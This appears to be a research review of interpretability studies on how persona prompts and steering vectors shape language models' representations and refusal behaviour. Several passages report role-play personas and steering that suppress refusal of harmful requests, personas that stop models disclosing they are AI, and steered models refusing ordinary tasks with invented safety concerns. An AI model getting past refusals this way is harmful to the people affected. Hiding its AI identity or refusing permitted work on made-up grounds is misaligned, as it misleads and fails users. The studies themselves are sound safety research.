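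Squaring these values shows that position accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the role. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant is thus a poor guide to what a character is like, which also affects how often it gives harmful answers.

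Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. This is close to the departure account, in which distance and content both contribute. But the single-speaker account can also explain the correlation between distance and harm. If villains tend to be further from the Assistant than decent characters are, distance would predict harm without causing it. This is plausible because subversive traits are also found at the far end.

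Comparing the angel with the default Assistant would reveal more than comparing it with the demon. Like the fictional judge considered earlier, the angel should refuse less often than the Assistant only if leaving the Assistant persona is enough to weaken refusal. Repeating this comparison with many benevolent roles, some near the Assistant and some far from it, would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the role's content.

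An Assistant-like personality does not always protect a model either. Conscientiousness is typical of the Assistant, yet the conscientious personality made Llama-2-7B far more vulnerable to one of the attacks Park and colleagues tested. Lu and colleagues studied different models, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

### The economist who is still an AI

Without steering, Qwen answered in the role of an economist that it came from Alibaba. Llama, given the same role and asked whether it was role-playing, answered yes. Both answers fit second-order simulation, in which the Assistant portrays the economist. But Llama often adopted a human identity without steering. In the role of a planner, for example, it gave its name as Ethan Thompson.

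In a wider test, *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) asked 16 open models how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three related questions. With no persona or a standard assistant prompt, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With four professional personas, the average fell to 36.2%, ranging from 24.0% for a neurosurgeon to 60.1% for a financial adviser. The neurosurgeon's prompt mentioned 25 years of experience, so the other details in a prompt may matter as much as the profession.

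A model that does not mention being an AI may still represent that it is one. When Diep added a line telling the neurosurgeon persona to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, the rate at which it disclosed being an AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the rate only to 26.2%. This suggests that the Assistant's identity often remains available to the model while it plays a role. On the single-speaker account, though, the extra line could instead describe a different character, one who has a "true nature" to reveal.

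Internal measurements can avoid this ambiguity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested models playing historical figures on statements that people of each figure's time believed. Prompting a model to play the figure reliably changed its answers but did not substantially change its internal representation of which statements were true. This fits portrayal, in which the character asserts something that the model still represents as false. The result is weaker evidence about opinion surveys, because a view about taxes or immigration is not simply true or false.

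The difference between portraying a character and speaking as that character may also be a matter of degree. In Gemma-3-4B, Danilov and colleagues found two features associated with what they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One was active in 7.7% of ordinary Assistant replies and in more than 90% of replies by each role-played character. The other was active in 4.3% of ordinary replies, 45% of the English teacher's, and at least 97.5% of the janitor's, the robot's and the dog's. Suppressing these features made the output read like an Assistant trying to portray a character, while strengthening them made it more literary and immersed.

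The teacher was also the character most like the Assistant in style. This matches the pattern in Lu and colleagues' work, where roles close to the Assistant usually kept its identity. The second feature also sometimes became active in ordinary conversations when users were upset, appearing in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress. The model can therefore enter this state without being given a character, so the state may be a component of both role-play and drift. Danilov and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so it is unknown whether the state also weakens refusal.

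### Archetypes and survey respondents

Lu and colleagues used archetypal roles, such as consultant and bard, chosen to differ widely in manner and outlook. A survey respondent, such as a 62-year-old Republican from Ohio, is not an archetype of this kind. The respondent could be close to the Assistant, since ordinary, practical people tend to fall near it, or further away, because someone with firm political views speaks differently from a chatbot that avoids taking sides.

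The map's principal components show only differences among the roles used to make it, starting with the largest. Those roles include ghosts and leviathans, so the difference between two voters could be too small to appear in the leading components, even if the model represents party affiliation clearly. Adding a few hundred survey respondents to the roles and asking them the same questions would show how far they are from the Assistant. Researchers would need to compare the respondents directly to find out how they differ from one another.

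## How political and demographic personas are represented

Political viewpoint is a good place to start comparing respondents because researchers can check a model's representation of a speaker against voting records and partisan text. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small chat models to produce a statement by each of 552 American politicians who served between 2019 and 2021. Political scientists score these politicians from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), mainly using their votes in Congress. Each prompt named the politician and stopped just before the statement. The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at that point, then fitted a separate probe to each head to predict the politician's score.

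In Llama-2-7b-chat, a linear probe on the best of the 1,024 attention heads predicted the scores of politicians left out of the fitting with a rank correlation of 0.85. The most accurate heads were mostly in the middle layers. Nonlinear probes did no better, so the information seems to be encoded linearly.

A model could store Elizabeth Warren's politics as a fact about her without adopting her viewpoint. The same objection applies to a second test, in which the probes also predicted the slant of news outlets the model was imitating, with a correlation of 0.80. The steering experiment is better evidence that these heads influence which views the model expresses, because changing their outputs made the model's own writing more liberal or more conservative.

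### A partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a similar direction using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Tam ran each tweet through Llama-3.1-8B and used a probe at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the difference in means at the same layer. Tam interprets this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but it could also arise because a probe can discount unrelated variation, such as differences in topic, and a difference in means cannot. Either way, the gap is a reason for caution about persona vectors, most of which are differences in means.

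Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction on 150 political prompts. When asked to continue a sentence about Medicare for All, the model called it "more equitable and effective" when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians and commentators. The same steering changed which cities the model recommended moving to, but not its advice about cars or home energy.

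Tam's direction can shift many political answers, but it does not contain everything the model represents about partisanship. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it. With the direction removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still gave a conservative argument against Medicare for All. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, similarly warn that a single political axis can confound several concepts, and use multiple dimensions instead.

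A persona also involves more than a partisan direction. To simulate an Ohio Republican, a model needs to represent the speaker, along with an age, a state and views that do not all follow the party line. Tam's probe learned to distinguish texts by their authors' party, so its direction may instead represent partisan content in general, whoever is speaking. Tam offers another interpretation, that the direction is part of the model's representation of its user.

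In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found that political steering vectors computed from English texts also shifted Llama-3.1-8B's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The vectors were differences in means, which they added to the outputs of 256 attention heads while the model answered a questionnaire of 62 political statements.

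Steering sometimes made the model's answers unusable. In Turkish, steering towards liberal views raised the average number of irrelevant or refused answers from 0.6 to 32.8, while steering towards conservative views lowered it to 0.1. In Romanian, steering towards conservative views caused the larger increase, from 2.9 to 25.6. The intervention more likely disrupted the model's ability to answer than made it refuse more under one political leaning, because the direction that produced more unusable answers differed between the two languages.

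### What post-training changes

In a second study, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined how post-training affects partisan representations by comparing the base and chat versions of the same Llama model. Both versions were given 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, and their activations were measured along the partisan direction. The standard deviation of these measurements fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the chat model.

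The two versions' completions also differed in point of view. Given the start of a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the base model continued in the Foundation's own voice, while the chat model introduced it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The chat model thus reported on a partisan instead of speaking as one, as the Assistant would with a respondent under second-order simulation. However, none of the prompts assigned a persona, so the Assistant had no instruction to speak as anyone else.

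Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure intact but cuts its connection to the output. That seems too strong, since steering the chat model along this direction changed its output in the earlier study. More likely, ordinary prompts no longer move the model far enough along the direction to noticeably change its output. The comparison also has a weakness because the direction came from the chat model, so the base model's wider range of scores may partly reflect something other than partisanship.

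### From the identity word to the answer

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) compared prompts that differed by a single word to find where in a model a persona first takes effect. Poonia and Jain told small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to answer as, for example, an Asian student, a white student or a good student, and then asked them factual multiple-choice questions. They selected questions that a model answered correctly under one identity and incorrectly under another. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the correct run into the incorrect one and measured how much this shifted the model towards the correct answer.

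In the main model, Llama 3.2 1B, the MLPs in the early layers and attention in the middle layers had the largest effects. Copying the output of the first of these MLPs at the identity word alone had almost the same effect as copying it at every position. The early MLPs affected the answer only through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers build a fuller representation of the identity, which attention in the middle layers then uses. Several attention heads in the middle layers attended more to words for race than to other identity words.

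The finding about the early layers partly follows from the method. The two prompts differ only in the identity word, so replacing an early representation of that word is almost the same as replacing the word itself. The role of the middle layers is more informative, and it is consistent with the location of the most predictive heads in Kim and colleagues' study and with Tam's finding that the partisan signal stabilizes around layer 14 of 32.

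These effects on factual answers were very small. The correct answer was on average 0.27 percentage points less probable for students described negatively than for those described positively. Answers to opinion questions could depend much more on the persona, and the model might use other components to produce them.

### Bunching in the late layers

Later layers might lose a respondent's identity even if the middle layers pick it up. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 500 simulated respondents the same question from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. At each layer, they measured how far each respondent's activation was from its near neighbours just before the model answered. The activations spread apart in the middle layers and bunched together again in the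 late ones. They found this pattern, which they call "diversity collapse", in all four models they tested.

They blame the collapse for the lack of variety in simulated surveys, arguing that a written persona's influence fades through the layers. But the similar answers could instead be causing the collapse. The late layers prepare the next token, which in this survey is the number of an answer. If 400 of the 500 simulated respondents are about to choose option 2, their activations should become similar even if the model still represents them as different people. The published comparison also covers only one question.

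Groups can bunch together and still be distinguishable. If two groups have centres 10 units apart and their members are scattered about 10 units around each centre, the groups overlap heavily. If the distance then shrinks to 1 and the scatter to 0.1, everyone is closer together but the groups are easy to separate. Tam's probe remained accurate through to the last layer, so information about party does not disappear, at least for political tweets. Fitting a probe for each respondent's attributes at every layer would show whether the same is true of simulated people.

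### Adding a demographic vector

Wang and colleagues tried to counter the bunching by adding identities directly to the activations. They covered 13 attributes, including sex, religion, education and household income. For each attribute, GPT-4o wrote 40 survey questions, and for each value of the attribute (such as "low income"), it wrote five persona prompts. The model under study answered the questions under these prompts, and the researchers averaged its activations over the tokens of each answer. The vector for value j is

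d_j = mean for value j − mean over all values of the attribute

Suppose activations average (1, 0) for low income, (3, 1) for middle income and (5, 5) for high income, with equal numbers of answers for each. Subtracting the overall mean, (3, 2), gives the vectors (−2, −2), (0, −1) and (2, 3). A typical value, such as middle income here, gets a short vector because its average is close to the overall mean.

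During the survey, the method adds the vectors for a respondent's attributes, each at a suitable layer, along with random noise:

h′ = h + d_j + ε

The noise ε stands for differences between people with the same attributes. The full method also gives the model a written profile of the respondent, translates the prompt into a language chosen at random from a set of five, and adds a vector learned from text in that language.

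Wang and colleagues simulated 100 real participants in the survey on 259 questions. They compared the overall distribution of answers with the real one using KL divergence, an error measure that is 0 for a perfect match. The results, including versions of the method with one part removed, were:

| Model | Written profile only | Persona vectors adapted to demographics | Full method | Full method without demographic vectors | Full method without noise |
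|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The full method reduced the error by 34 to 60% compared with a written profile. It also brought the variety of answers much closer to that of real people. In Llama, the gap in variety, measured by entropy, fell from 0.38 to 0.004.

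The second column of results shows a simpler version of the same idea, the standard procedure for persona vectors, which adds all the vectors at one layer. In three of the four models, this was less accurate than describing the respondent in words. The choice of layer evidently matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues assigned the attributes to random layers in Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose to 1.05 in one trial and 1.41 in another, worse than leaving out the demographic vectors. They had chosen the best layer for each attribute by comparing simulated answers with real ones, so the method relied partly on the kind of data it was meant to predict.

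The overall distribution also cannot show whether each vector has the effect its label describes. A simulated population could become more realistic because its members disagree more, even if the "low income" vector doesn't make anyone answer like a poorer person. Shuffling the vectors among respondents would test this. If the error stayed about as low, the improvement would come from the added variety rather than the identities.

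Fresh noise can also change a simulated respondent's answer when the question is repeated. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found similar inconsistency with other ways of making answers more varied, such as a higher temperature or an added life story. In one of their models, simulated respondents were 33 to 59% as consistent as real people questioned ten days apart. They did not test Wang and colleagues' method, but its noise could have the same effect.

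### The same recipe as trait vectors

A demographic vector is almost the same calculation as a trait vector. If an attribute has two values, a and b, with equal numbers of answers,

d_a = mean_a − ½ (mean_a + mean_b) = ½ (mean_a − mean_b)

This is half the difference in means, while a persona vector for a trait is the whole difference. The procedures are otherwise much the same.

The subtraction gives a vector for any two sets of text, such as French and German or harmful and harmless requests, so finding vectors for both demographic identities and character traits does not show that they use the same mechanism. Two such vectors can point in unrelated directions and influence different parts of the network. Wang and colleagues measured only survey answers, so their experiment does not show whether a demographic vector changes refusal.

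Similarity between the two kinds of vector could also come from the prompts. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include attitudes typical of each group, though they removed explicit stereotypes by hand. Their example of a low-income persona is struggling financially, cautious, and sceptical of large corporations. Its vector would mix income with temperament and political opinion, and any overlap with a trait vector might come from the temperament.

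### When "liberal" comes to mean "good"

All these methods treat a persona as something to add to the model's activations. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instead asked whether a persona changes how the model's concepts relate to one another. They used short system prompts to have eight open models respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For comparison, they ran the models with no system prompt, and separately with an instruction to be a helpful AI assistant.

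Under each condition, the researchers recorded activations for 9,493 common words, using short prompts such as a question about what the word brings to mind. They also built 33 axes, each from ten pairs of opposites. The good–bad axis, for example, is the average difference in activations between words for good and words for bad. They rebuilt the axes under every persona, so they could see whether the relations between concepts changed.

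The main results are from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a weak association between "liberal" and "good" (0.21), and the liberal persona produced a strong one (0.75). Under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

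Other concepts shifted less between personas. "Collective" aligned with "strong" and "successful" under the liberal persona but was almost unrelated to them under the conservative one. "Hard", as opposed to "soft", aligned with "good" only under the conservative persona. Most relations barely changed, since words like "lawyer" and "attorney" stay close whatever the speaker's politics.

To see whether the changes followed a common pattern, Kozlowski and colleagues took the cosine between every pair of the 33 axes under the liberal persona and subtracted the corresponding cosine under the conservative one. The resulting 528 differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. The researchers also trained simple word-embedding models, which represent words based on the words that appear near them, on separate collections of liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign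 emails. The differences between those two sets of embeddings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas. A one-sentence prompt therefore reproduces much of the contrast between the two sides' actual writing.

This could mean that the model adopts the character's way of thinking. It could also mean that the Assistant is portraying a conservative and preparing a conservative reply, since the measurements come from the last token before the answer. Averaging over the whole user message instead gave a nearly identical pattern, but the differences were about half as large. So some of the change is already present while the model reads the message, and some appears to be preparation for the answer. Neither part shows whether the Assistant is still playing the persona.

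### One added vector or many changed relations

The change in the axes is hard to explain if a persona only adds a vector. Suppose that, at the layer measured, a persona adds the same vector v to the activation of every word. For a pair of opposites with activations p and n,

(p + v) − (n + v) = p − n

The vector cancels, so the axis and its angle to every other axis do not change. A constant shift at layer 24 therefore cannot make "liberal" align with "good".

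But a shift in an earlier layer can change how concepts relate, because the layers that follow are not linear. For example, a simplified unit might pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. If two words give it inputs of −1 and 1, its outputs are 0 and 1, a difference of 1. If a persona adds 2 to both inputs, the outputs are 1 and 3, and the difference doubles. If it subtracts 2, both outputs are 0 and the difference disappears. The two descriptions of a persona can therefore both be right, because a simple shift in the middle layers can change the relations between concepts in later ones.

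Steering offers a way to check whether the changed relations affect behaviour. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along one axis while it judged words on another. For instance, they steered towards "soft" while the model decided whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad". If two axes point in similar directions, a push along the first should spill over into judgements on the second. The researchers tested all 1,056 combinations of a steering axis and a different judgement axis, and correlated the spillovers with the angles between axes under each condition:

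| Source of the angles | Spillovers under the liberal persona | Spillovers under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The angles between axes under a given persona predicted that persona's behaviour best. When two axes were closer under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, the spillover between them was usually larger under the liberal persona too (r = 0.69).

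These results only moderately favour the account in which a persona changes how concepts relate. The helpful assistant's angles predicted the spillovers almost as well, so most of the structure is common to all three speakers. The axes also differ between personas. A "liberal" axis built under the liberal persona already points partly towards "good", so part of the difference in spillover could come from the vector the researchers added rather than from how the model processed it. Adding an identical vector under both personas would separate these two explanations.

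Tam's steering results also fit this account better than the view that personas are fixed, independent vectors. Steering along one direction had effects that depended on the topic, and removing that direction did not remove partisanship. But steering along it often reversed a political position, so a vector may be a good way to trigger the change even if it describes the whole persona poorly. The missing experiment is to add a partisan vector without a persona prompt and rebuild the 33 axes. If "conservative" then aligned with "good", the vector would have reproduced the reorganisation as well as the opinions.

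This distinction affects how to test for a mechanism shared with role-play attacks. The cosine between a persona vector and the refusal direction can detect a persona that directly opposes refusal, but it can miss one that leaves that direction unchanged and alters which requests activate it, for example by making a forbidden act seem admirable. The political personas show little sign of such a change for ordinary wrongdoing. Probes trained without a persona still separated acceptable from unacceptable actions under both personas, although their outputs on controversial issues shifted. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test rule-breaking characters, for whom the relation between "good" and "harmful" might differ much more from the Assistant's.

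## Interventions that test whether personas share machinery and affect refusal

A deliberately evil character is a good test of whether a persona can reverse how a model ranks harmful and harmless acts. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues used one in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They asked whether different characters use the same internal direction to represent their preferences. The other characters were a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

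### A preference direction found in the Assistant

To infer preferences, the researchers showed Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, with no persona prompt, and had it complete whichever it chose. The 6,000 tasks included coding, mathematics, fiction and harmful requests. From these choices they estimated a utility u for each task, so that the probability of choosing task A over task B depends mainly on u(A) − u(B). They then fitted a probe to predict utility from the activation at the end of each task's text. The probe's weights are the preference direction. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

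Next, they applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations under the evil persona. The two characters' preferences had a correlation of −0.146, so if the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's preferences. Instead, the correlation was 0.243. It was positive for all 42 ways of training a probe on one of the seven characters (including the Assistant) and applying it to another.

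A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences, so the transfer is far from complete. Among the six characters other than the Assistant, a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the preferences of the character it was applied to, but at 0.67 with those of the character it was trained on. Each probe thus carried over much of its original character's preferences. Training on four characters instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71. The characters therefore share something that a probe trained on only one of them captures poorly.

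If second-order simulation were correct, and the model were always simulating the Assistant playing each character, the probes' errors might lean towards the Assistant's preferences in particular. They leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's. This is only mild evidence against second-order simulation, because the Assistant might represent only a villain's preferences while portraying one.

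Probes transferred less reliably to and from characters trained into the model's weights. A probe from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned characters tested. But transfer between the default Assistant in Qwen-3.5-122B and a sadist trained into the same model gave correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

### Is the probe only reading the words?

The evil persona's prompt describes cruelty and harmful tasks involve cruelty, so a probe could respond to that similarity without detecting any preference. To check this, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers but does not play a character.

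The experiment paired 500 harmful requests with harmless counterparts and added a compliant answer to each request. Under the Assistant persona, Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe scored them 3.23 points lower under the Assistant and 1.01 points lower under the evil persona, so the gap shrank but did not reverse. The words alone, at least as this encoder represents them, do not explain the reversal in Gemma.

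This control has limits, because the encoder's ratings of true and false statements did reverse when a prompt told the model to lie. A reversal therefore does not always indicate something beyond the text. The evil persona's reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only once the harmful answer was in place. In Gemma at the end of the request, and in Qwen at both points, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed but did not reverse.

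### Steering what the characters choose

To test whether the preference direction influences choices, the researchers steered Gemma by adding the direction to the activations for one task's words in each pair and subtracting it from the activations for the other's. With no persona, this moved the chance that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. Across the six other characters, the average went from about 5% to about 95%, and the least responsive character still shifted by 81 percentage points. A random direction of the same strength had no effect on the Assistant's choices.

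The exact figures somewhat overstate the effect because the researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results. But that choice is unlikely to have produced an effect this large. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect.

The direction can control choices, but the model doesn't need it to make them. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99% of choices stayed the same. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96% the same. They suggest that the computation is spread across many other directions. The steering result also did not extend to the larger model. In a small pilot on Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering along it moved choices by only about 6 points.

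### From preferences to refusals

The same direction affects refusal. Steering the default Assistant towards higher utility raised its compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering the other way reduced compliance with harmless requests from 100% to 70%, and Gemma justified some of these refusals with invented safety concerns.

The utility direction differs from the refusal direction because steering either way along it can produce refusals, though for opposite reasons. When steered strongly towards higher utility, Gemma sometimes declined ordinary work as beneath it. This may be because the model evaluates a request before deciding whether to refuse, and steering changes that evaluation.

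An experiment with longer prompts supports this explanation. In one prompt, a finance chief wants help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, which the model would normally point out as a problem. Steering only the words that described the tip-off suppressed the warning. In harmless versions of such prompts, steering the corresponding words the opposite way led Gemma to report an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage of similar length.

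The evil persona's refusals are evidence against the single-speaker account, in which a villain's preferences and willingness to help should change together. The prompt changed which tasks Gemma preferred, yet without steering, the evil persona complied with none of the harmful requests tested. A moderate amount of steering raised compliance to 95% under the evil persona, compared with 45% under the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues attribute the compliance to a shift in persona, because steering also made the evil persona's answers more evil. But the Assistant complied nearly half the time while its rated evilness stayed at the bottom of the scale, so the direction must weaken refusal to some extent without making the speaker more evil. The paper describes a random-direction control for choices but not for these refusal tests.

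### Preference or obedience

The direction may instead track how closely the model follows its prompt. Following the prompt more closely would make the evil persona more evil and the Assistant more willing to do what users ask, even if the two personas shared no representation of preference.

Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. They fitted the probe without a persona prompt, so it had no persona instruction to learn from. Steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, contrary to its description. Steering also worked nearly as well when they moved the description to an earlier message, with the chance of choosing a given task ranging from 10 to 90% instead of 6 to 94%. Finally, at both extremes of steering, Gemma refused requests instead of obeying them.

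These results make obedience to the persona prompt an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a simpler kind of obedience. The direction might mark a piece of text as the thing to act on. Adding it to a task's words would then make any character choose that task, and adding it to a harmful request would make the model carry the request out. Asking Gemma which of two tasks to discard would help show whether the direction does this or represents preference. Gemma should keep the task with the added direction if the direction represents preference, and discard that task if the direction marks what to act on.

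### A compliant persona and the late gate

Zhong and Li steered Llama towards a compliant persona, which almost eliminated its refusals of 313 harmful requests. They argue that the model still computes a refusal, but the persona blocks it late in the network, before it reaches the output.

Their main evidence comes from removing the compliant direction again at different layers:

| Condition | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
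|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Steering, nothing removed | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Removed two layers before the steering | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Removed two layers after | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Removed four layers after | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed two layers after | 1.6% | 32.3% |

A short calculation shows why the 96.8% in Llama is close to automatic. Let h be an activation before steering and v the compliant direction, scaled to length 1. Adding αv and then removing everything along v gives

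(h + αv) − ((h + αv) · v) v = h − (h · v) v

The steering strength α has disappeared, so the model is in the same state as an unsteered model with its natural component along v removed. The experiment therefore shows that Llama does not need that component to refuse, but it does not show how the steering suppressed refusal.

Even the more informative 85.9% figure partly reflects removal simply undoing the steering. Each layer only adds to the activation it receives, so most of the added vector is probably still there two layers later. The figure does show that the steering had done little lasting damage by then. Two layers further on, removal restored only about half of the refusals, so more of the effect had spread beyond the original direction.

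This pattern does not establish that the gate is late. Removing the vector at a layer before it is added cannot help, and removing it many layers later should help less, wherever in the network a persona normally acts. Zhong and Li added the compliant direction at only one layer, which was already late. Adding it at a range of layers would better locate the effect.

Zhong and Li also tried adding the refusal direction to the steered model. Adding it at an early layer left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at one late layer raised the rate to 42.8% and adding it at two raised it to 65.5%. They conclude that persona steering blocks refusal after the model has computed it. But the early addition came before the steering and the late ones came after it, so the late additions may have had more influence on the output. With the early addition, one automatic judge also marked 98.1% of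 the answers unsafe, while another found almost no harmful information in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their claim on the removal experiments instead.

### How much of the compliant persona is refusal?

The cosine of −0.18 between the compliant and refusal directions in Llama is small, and Zhong and Li take it to rule out direct cancellation. Under strong steering, however, a small cosine can still matter. Suppose the added vector has length 40. Its component along the refusal direction is then

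40 × (−0.18) = −7.2

If harmful and harmless requests normally differ by 6 units along that direction, the push is enough to erase the difference. These numbers are illustrative, but the possibility is easy to test by removing the overlap from the compliant vector before adding it, which would leave √(1 − 0.18²), or about 98%, of the vector's length. If the trimmed vector suppressed refusal just as well, direct cancellation could not explain the effect.

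Zhong and Li's method of building the direction raises a related doubt. They contrasted instructions to answer fully and directly with instructions to withhold information, deflect or refuse. The "compliant persona" is therefore partly the opposite of an instruction to refuse, and steering towards it reduces refusals, as one would expect. This would also fit the earlier findings that models have several directions for refusal. Steering with a trait that has no obvious connection to refusing would be a stronger test. Zhong and Li extracted eight such traits, including patient and arrogant, but used them only to study the tone of the model's answers.

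The random control is also incomplete. The study removed a random direction from the steered model but did not report adding one to the unsteered model. Without that comparison, some of the fall in refusals could come from disturbing the activations in any direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, includes this control by comparing each persona vector with ten random vectors added at the same strength.

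Zhong and Li labelled 56.2% of Llama's steered answers degenerate, but this does not confirm such a disturbance. The steered model answered all 50 harmless questions in a separate test coherently, so steering had not damaged it in general. The label also covers every answer that contained no listed refusal phrase and that neither of two judges marked harmful. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's answers received it, which suggests that it includes some safe answers or unusually worded refusals as well as broken text. The safest conclusion is that steering stopped Llama from refusing in its usual words, and that fewer than half of the resulting answers were clearly harmful.

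In their conference abstract, Zhong and Li make the more modest claim that late persona and refusal representations interact, which fits the evidence better than calling the relationship a gate. The experiment concerns a trait in isolation, so it does not show what happens when a prompt describes a whole person.

### The same personality, prompted and steered

Steering a model's traits turns out to be very different from prompting it with a persona. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving four models the same 24 personalities, which were built from high and low levels of the Big Five traits. One method used a system prompt of about 50 words to describe the personality. The other added the corresponding trait vectors to the model's activations, summing them when a personality combined several traits. Each version then received about 380 harmful requests,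 with no further attack, and an automatic judge marked the answers as safe or unsafe.

The "conscientious cooperator" is high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness. The neutral prompt describes a helpful AI assistant with moderate traits. The rates of unsafe answers were as follows:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Cooperator, prompted | Cooperator, steered | Average of 24, prompted | Average of 24, steered |
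|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 3.7% | 81.8% | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 28.9% | 3.5% |

The prompted results are some of the best evidence for the departure account. The neutral prompt describes an AI assistant, while the others describe a person. In 94 of the 96 combinations of personality and model, the model gave more unsafe answers when prompted as the person than as the assistant. Even the conscientious cooperator, the personality closest to the fictional judge, led to slightly more unsafe answers in all four models, which the single-speaker account does not predict.

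But the size of the effect depended mostly on the character. Llama gave unsafe answers 41.4% of the time as a careless person, compared with 5.4% as a conscientious one. The differences for the cooperator ranged from 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points, and the smallest could be chance. Park and colleagues found no unsafe answers under any of their personality prompts without an attack, but they tested far fewer requests. Repeating the comparison with a neutral prompt that describes an ordinary person would help, since the wording "helpful AI assistant" might itself encourage refusal.

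Steering gave a very different picture. The conscientious cooperator was among the safest prompted personalities in Llama but had the highest rate of unsafe answers when steered. Li and colleagues call this the "prosocial persona paradox". They explain it partly by geometry, because Llama's vector for conscientiousness points slightly away from refusal. Their results for single traits in Llama allow a closer look:

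| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Prompted, high | Prompted, low | Steered, high | Steered, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.09 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% |

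The cosines help explain which end of each trait is riskier under steering. For every trait except extraversion, whose cosine is close to zero, the end pointing away from refusal produced more unsafe answers than the other end. But the cosines do not explain why both ends of every trait produced more unsafe answers than the neutral prompt's 3.3%. The two ends are the same vector with opposite signs, so if steering one way weakens refusal, steering the other way should strengthen it. Yet steering toward low openness produced unsafe answers 40.7% of the time. Steering this strongly may weaken Llama's refusals in any direction, with the trait adding to or subtracting from that effect. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this, but the study does not report doing so.

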